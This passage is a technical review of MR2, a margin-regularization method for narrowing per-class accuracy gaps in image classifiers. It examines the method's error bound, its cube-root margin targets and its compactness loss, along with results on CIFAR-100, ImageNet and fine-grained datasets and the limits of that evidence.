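In *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, Beier Zhu and colleagues base the margins on the features instead. Three of the seven authors, including Cui, also wrote *Classes Are Not Equal*.

As in Pukowski and Osmani's measure of difficulty, the margin of an image is the lead of its true class over the highest-scoring other class. MR2 sets a target $\gamma_y$ for each class and divides the score differences by it:

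$$\ell_\gamma=\ln\Big[1+\sum_{y'\ne y}\exp\Big(\frac{z_{y'}-z_y}{\gamma_y}\Big)\Big].$$

Doubling $\gamma_y$ doubles the lead that an image of class $y$ needs to reach a given low loss.

### The error bound and the cube root

The targets come from a bound on the error rate for new images. Let $q_k$ be the mean squared length of the feature vectors in class $k$. It has two parts,

$$q_k=\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2+s_k^2,$$

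where $\mu_k$ is the average feature vector of the class and $s_k^2$ is the mean squared distance of its images from that average, which measures spread. With $K$ classes, $N$ training images and weight vectors no longer than $\Lambda$, Beier Zhu and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$\text{error}\ \le\ \frac{1}{\ln 2}\,\hat L_\gamma+\frac{4\sqrt2\,\Lambda K}{\sqrt N}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{q_k}{\gamma_k^2}}+\text{a small term}.$$

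Here $\hat L_\gamma$ is the average training loss computed with the targets. The middle term, called the complexity term, grows with the length of the features and shrinks as the targets grow. But very large targets make the training loss hard to reduce, so the method fixes the average target at $\bar c$. The problem is then how best to divide the fixed total among the classes.

The answer comes from minimizing $\sum_k q_k/\gamma_k^2$ while the sum of the targets stays constant. At the minimum, moving a little of the budget from one class to another must change nothing, so the slope $-2q_k/\gamma_k^3$ must be the same for every class. This gives

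$$\gamma_k\propto q_k^{1/3}.$$

For two classes with $q$ equal to 1 and 8, the cube roots are 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so the targets are two thirds and four thirds of $\bar c$. With $\bar c=1$, the cube-root rule gives a sum of 2.25 + 4.5 = 6.75, compared with 1 + 8 = 9 for equal targets.

The rule doesn't equalize the classes. In a similar bound for a single class, the complexity term is proportional to $\sqrt{q_k}/\gamma_k$. This term is 2.8 times as large for the second class as for the first with equal targets, and 1.4 times as large with the cube-root rule. Targets proportional to $\sqrt{q_k}$ would make the two terms equal but raise the sum to 7.3. MR2 therefore minimizes a bound on overall error, and any benefit to the worst class is a by-product.

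The bound is also far too loose to guarantee any particular accuracy. If every training image reaches its target lead, the complexity term is at least $2\sqrt2\,K^{3/2}/\sqrt N$, which is about 13 on CIFAR-100 and 79 on ImageNet, while an error rate can't exceed 1. Bounds for neural networks are often this loose. Researchers can still use them to find a good rule, but the evidence for the rule has to come from experiments.

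Cortes and colleagues had already derived a similar rule, with targets proportional to $N_k^{1/3}r_k^{2/3}$, where $r_k$ is the length of the longest feature vector in the class. When all classes are the same size, this is also a cube-root rule, but it uses the largest squared length instead of the mean. Cortes and colleagues aim for the best overall accuracy, not equal treatment of classes, so on long-tailed data their rule gives common classes the larger margins, the opposite of LDAM. Their test sets are also long-tailed, so rare classes hardly affect the accuracies they report.

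### How much the targets depend on spread

Beier Zhu and colleagues motivate the rule by the greater feature spread of hard classes, but on ImageNet spread contributes only about a tenth of $q_k$, and the class mean contributes the rest. They find that spread averages 0.33 times the length of the class mean, which is about 0.11 when squared. If two classes have means of equal length, and one has a spread of 0.3 times that length and the other 0.6, their targets differ by only 8%. An easy class with a slightly longer mean could therefore get a larger target than a hard one.

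The link is weaker still for CLIP, which scales every feature vector to length 1, so $q_k$ is 1 for every class, however spread out its images are. MR2 therefore uses a different measure of length here, the cube root of the sum of the cubed absolute values of the coordinates. Among vectors of ordinary length 1, this measure is higher for those with a few large coordinates than for those with many moderate ones, which is not the same as spread within a class.

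The exact measure of length seems to matter little. As the exponent in this formula varied from 1 to 9, the hard tier gained between 3.5 and 5.2 points on CIFAR-100 and between 1.8 and 3.0 on ImageNet, so the method may work for reasons other than the one that inspired it. Shuffling the targets among the classes would help test this. If the gains remained, they could not come from matching each class to its target.

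A larger target also has a different effect from a larger weight. The table shows how strongly one image affects the scores during training with two classes, for each of the two targets in the example above.

| Lead of the correct class | Pull with target 2/3 | Pull with target 4/3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (misclassified) | 1.23 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

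With the larger target, misclassified images have less than half as much influence on training, and images that are already correct by a clear lead have more. JTT does the reverse by concentrating on the errors. MR2's approach may be safer if many errors in hard classes come from bad labels or ambiguous pictures, though no experiment has isolated this effect.

### Keeping the features of a class together

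MR2's other loss acts on the representation. It penalizes an image $x$ whose features $\phi(x)$ are far from those of other images $x^+$ in its class:

$$\ell_{\bar s}=\ln\Big[1+\sum_{x^+}\exp\big(\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x^+)\rVert^2-2\bar s\big)\Big],$$

where $\bar s$ is the average of $s_k^2$ over all classes. The factor of 2 is there because the squared distance between two random images of a class averages $2s_k^2$. The penalty is therefore small for pairs closer together than is typical across the dataset and grows quickly beyond that.

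If $\bar s=3$, the threshold is 6. In a compact class with $s_k^2=1$, a typical pair has a squared distance of 2 and adds $e^{-4}$, or about 0.02, to the sum. In a spread-out class with $s_k^2=5$, a typical pair has a squared distance of 10 and adds $e^{4}$, or about 55. All classes share one threshold, so the penalty acts mostly on the spread-out ones. The full training loss is $\ell_\gamma+\lambda\,\ell_{\bar s}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

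### Results on seven datasets

Beier Zhu and colleagues tested MR2 on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and the five fine-grained datasets that Cui and colleagues used. They compared it with 14 baselines, including ordinary training, and ran every experiment three times. DRO and its variant FairDRO normally need group labels, so the researchers used the classes as groups. The table shows a selection of the results, with ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 and a fine-tuned CLIP ResNet-50 on ImageNet. DRL is a representation-learning method designed for long-tailed data.

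| Method | CIFAR-100, easy | CIFAR-100, hard | CIFAR-100, overall | ImageNet, easy | ImageNet, hard | ImageNet, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.5% | 56.7% | 70.9% | 91.1% | 56.4% | 75.2% |
| LfF | 83.6% | 53.7% | 69.1% | 90.2% | 55.2% | 74.4% |
| JTT | 84.3% | 56.2% | 70.6% | 90.7% | 55.7% | 74.8% |
| LDAM | 84.7% | 57.0% | 71.1% | 91.5% | 56.1% | 75.4% |
| DRO | 85.1% | 57.2% | 71.6% | 91.0% | 57.2% | 75.9% |
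| DRL | 85.5% | 57.7% | 71.9% | 91.4% | 56.6% | 75.5% |
| FairDRO | 85.7% | 57.7% | 72.0% | 91.5% | 57.3% | 76.1% |
| MR2 | 85.9% | 61.9% | 73.9% | 91.5% | 59.6% | 76.9% |

LfF and JTT again do worse than ordinary training. LDAM's margins make almost no difference, as expected when class sizes are equal. FairDRO is the strongest baseline overall on both datasets. MR2 is within 0.2 points of FairDRO on the easy tier, but 4.2 points ahead on CIFAR-100's hard tier and 2.3 points ahead on ImageNet's.

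The gains also appear with other networks:

| Network | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-100** | | | |
| ResNet-20 | 83.3% → 84.4% | 53.0% → 56.7% | 68.7% → 70.9% |
| WideResNet-22-10 | 89.6% → 90.7% | 65.4% → 70.2% | 78.4% → 81.2% |
| **ImageNet** | | | |
| ResNet-50, from scratch | 88.5% → 89.9% | 52.6% → 55.9% | 71.7% → 74.2% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive pre-training, frozen | 89.0% → 89.6% | 50.7% → 52.7% | 71.1% → 72.4% |
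| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 91.4% → 91.7% | 57.0% → 59.8% | 75.6% → 77.1% |
| ViT-B/16, masked pre-training | 94.5% → 94.8% | 62.7% → 66.1% | 80.4% → 82.0% |

On the fine-grained datasets, accuracy on the hard tier rose by between 1.1 points (Food101) and 2.4 points (FGVCAircraft). The FGVCAircraft increase was from 8.4% to 10.8%, so even with MR2, the model correctly classifies on average only about one in ten images from the hardest third of aircraft classes.

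Some of the baselines are weak. With ordinary training, the ResNet-50 trained from scratch reaches 71.7% overall, while Cui and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 77.8% overall and 59.4% on the hard tier, also with ordinary training and in the same number of passes. Adding MR2 raises the weaker network only to 74.2% overall and 55.9% on the hard tier. A better training recipe therefore improved accuracy more than MR2 did, and MR2 may help less when the recipe is already strong.

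One experiment partly addresses this concern. The CLIP ResNet-50 scored 57.5% on the hard tier with AutoAugment alone and 61.1% with MR2 added. This gain was at least as large as MR2's gain with standard augmentation, so MR2 and AutoAugment seem to correct different errors.

MR2 can also be combined with corrections for class size. On CIFAR100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100, a class-size correction called logit adjustment raised accuracy on the hard tier from 5.4% to 15.6%, and adding MR2 raised it to 18.9%. Accuracy on the easy tier fell from 69.6% to 66.9% with logit adjustment alone, but was 68.1% with both.

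### Which part of the method does the work

Beier Zhu and colleagues separated the two losses on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-32:

| Training | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 71.0% | 56.7% | 70.9% |
| Same target for every class | 84.6% | 70.8% | 56.5% | 70.6% |
| Cube-root targets | 85.1% | 72.9% | 60.4% | 72.8% |
| Compactness loss, threshold of zero | 85.0% | 72.2% | 57.6% | 71.6% |
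| Compactness loss | 85.4% | 73.1% | 58.8% | 72.3% |
| Both losses (MR2) | 85.9% | 73.8% | 61.9% | 73.9% |

A single target for all classes does nothing, so the difference between classes must matter, though the reason for it is unclear. The cube-root targets alone provide 3.7 of the 5.2 points gained on the hard tier. On ImageNet, the targets' share of the gain varies. For the CLIP ResNet-50, the targets alone raised overall accuracy by 0.7 points, and the compactness loss added another 1.0.

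In the network with frozen features, only the classifier head could change, so MR2 used only its targets. Accuracy still rose by 2.0 points on the hard tier and 1.3 points overall. Cui and colleagues attributed the class gap on balanced data to the representation. Most of the gap remains, which is compatible with their view, but the gains show that an ordinary head can miss some useful information in the features even when the classes are balanced.

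The results don't depend on very precise tuning. Hard-tier accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed between 60.8% and 61.9% for average targets from 0.5 to 5, and between 60.7% and 61.9% for values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.9.

### How much the gap narrows

MR2 narrows the gap between the easy and hard tiers from 27.8 to 24.0 points on CIFAR-100, a 14% reduction, and from 34.7 to 31.9 points on ImageNet, an 8% reduction.

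Better networks also tend to narrow the gap in points, so some of MR2's gain on hard classes may reflect its higher overall accuracy. In the results of Cui and colleagues, the hard tier gained about 1.6 points for each point of overall accuracy. At that rate, MR2's overall gains would predict hard-tier gains of 4.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on ImageNet, close to the observed 5.2 and 3.2. The rate is lower among the ordinary networks in the MR2 experiments, at about 1.3 on CIFAR-100 and 1.2 on ImageNet, which predicts gains of only 3.8 and 2.0. Depending on the rate used, an estimated 0.5 to 1.4 points of the hard-tier gain are specific to hard classes, and the rest is general improvement.

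MR2 looks better when measured by relative reduction in error. On CIFAR-100, it removes 12% of the errors on the hard tier and 9% of those on the easy tier. On ImageNet, it removes 7% and 4%. The share removed is larger on the hard tier for eight of the ten networks tested on these two datasets. Masked pre-training and data augmentation removed a larger share of errors on the easy tier than on the hard tier, so MR2 seems to target the hard classes better than they do.

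The gain on the easy tier is less certain than the gain on the hard tier. The standard deviations across the three runs, apparently given as fractions, correspond to 0.1 to 0.4 points, far less than the hard-tier gains of 2.0 to 5.2 points. The easy tier's 0.4-point gain with the CLIP ResNet-50 is less than twice its standard error of about 0.24 points, so it shows only that easy classes did not lose much accuracy on average. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* describes MR2 as having no trade-off for easy classes, which is true of the tier averages, but individual easy classes could still have lost accuracy, as many classes did with Mixup and CutMix.

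### The ranking and the worst class

Beier Zhu and colleagues sort the classes into three equal tiers by accuracy, as Cui and colleagues did, but don't say whether each method gets its own ranking. If the ordinary network's test accuracies set the tiers for all methods, ranking bias would make every other network look better on the hard tier and worse on the easy one.

The baselines suggest that any such effect is small. EQL, another long-tailed method, is nearly the same as ordinary training when class sizes are equal. If the ranking favoured retrained networks, EQL should gain on the hard tier of CIFAR-100, but it loses 0.3 points there and 0.1 on the easy tier. The network with the same target for every class also loses slightly on the hard tier. Ranking bias is therefore unlikely to explain a gain of 5.2 points.

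The results for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet don't include worst-class accuracy, and a gain of a few points across a third of the classes is weak evidence of improvement on the worst one. For example, Cui and colleagues' pre-trained ViT-B was far more accurate than their ResNet-50 on ImageNet's hard tier but barely more accurate on the worst class.

Single-class results are available for CIFAR-10, where the networks trained on only a tenth of the images so that the classes would differ more.

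| Class | Ordinary training | MR2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 91.4% | 92.1% | 0.7 points |
| Truck | 87.1% | 89.0% | 1.9 points |
| Dog | 70.5% | 77.3% | 6.8 points |
| Bird | 70.1% | 78.3% | 8.2 points |
| Cat | 62.5% | 71.6% | 9.1 points |

All ten classes improved, and worst-class error fell from 37.5% to 28.4%. With 1,000 test images per class, that drop is well beyond sampling error. It's the best evidence that MR2 can help the worst class and not just the hard tier. But overall accuracy also rose by four points, and ten classes with 500 training images each are much easier to classify than ImageNet's thousand.

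### Label problems and competing methods

MR2's authors say it doesn't address label noise or classes that appear together in the same picture. Both are common among ImageNet's hard classes. If a picture fits "screen" and "monitor" equally well, a larger margin target trains the network to score one label further above the other, even though neither deserves a higher score. The compactness loss likewise pulls a ferret mislabelled as a polecat towards the real polecats. Rescoring the same networks with the ReaL labels would show how much of the ImageNet gain comes from better recognition and how much from closer agreement with the original labels.

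Other researchers have tried to measure difficulty without a trained network. *Intrinsic Dimensionality as a Model-Free Measure of Class Imbalance* (2025) uses a class's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which its images vary. The test dataset, SVCI-20, combines the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with ten classes of house-number digits, with the same number of training images in each class. The CIFAR-10 classes had much higher dimensions than the digits, and training that accounted for dimension did better than methods based on class size. This is an easy test, because photographs of animals and vehicles obviously vary more than digits. It doesn't show whether the measure could tell hard classes from easy ones within CIFAR-100.

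The closest competitor is Pukowski and Osmani's use of generated images, which narrowed their gap by 16% on CIFAR-100 and from 4.3 points to 2.9 on CIFAR-10. MR2 narrowed the gap on CIFAR-100 by a similar amount, 14%, although the two studies used different networks and grouped the classes differently. MR2 doesn't need an image generator. A developer could also use both methods together, because MR2 changes the loss and the other method changes the data.

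No independent team appears to have replicated MR2's results as of December 2026. The code is public, so a replication could start from a stronger ResNet-50, rank the classes on separate images, and report worst-10 accuracy under both sets of ImageNet labels.
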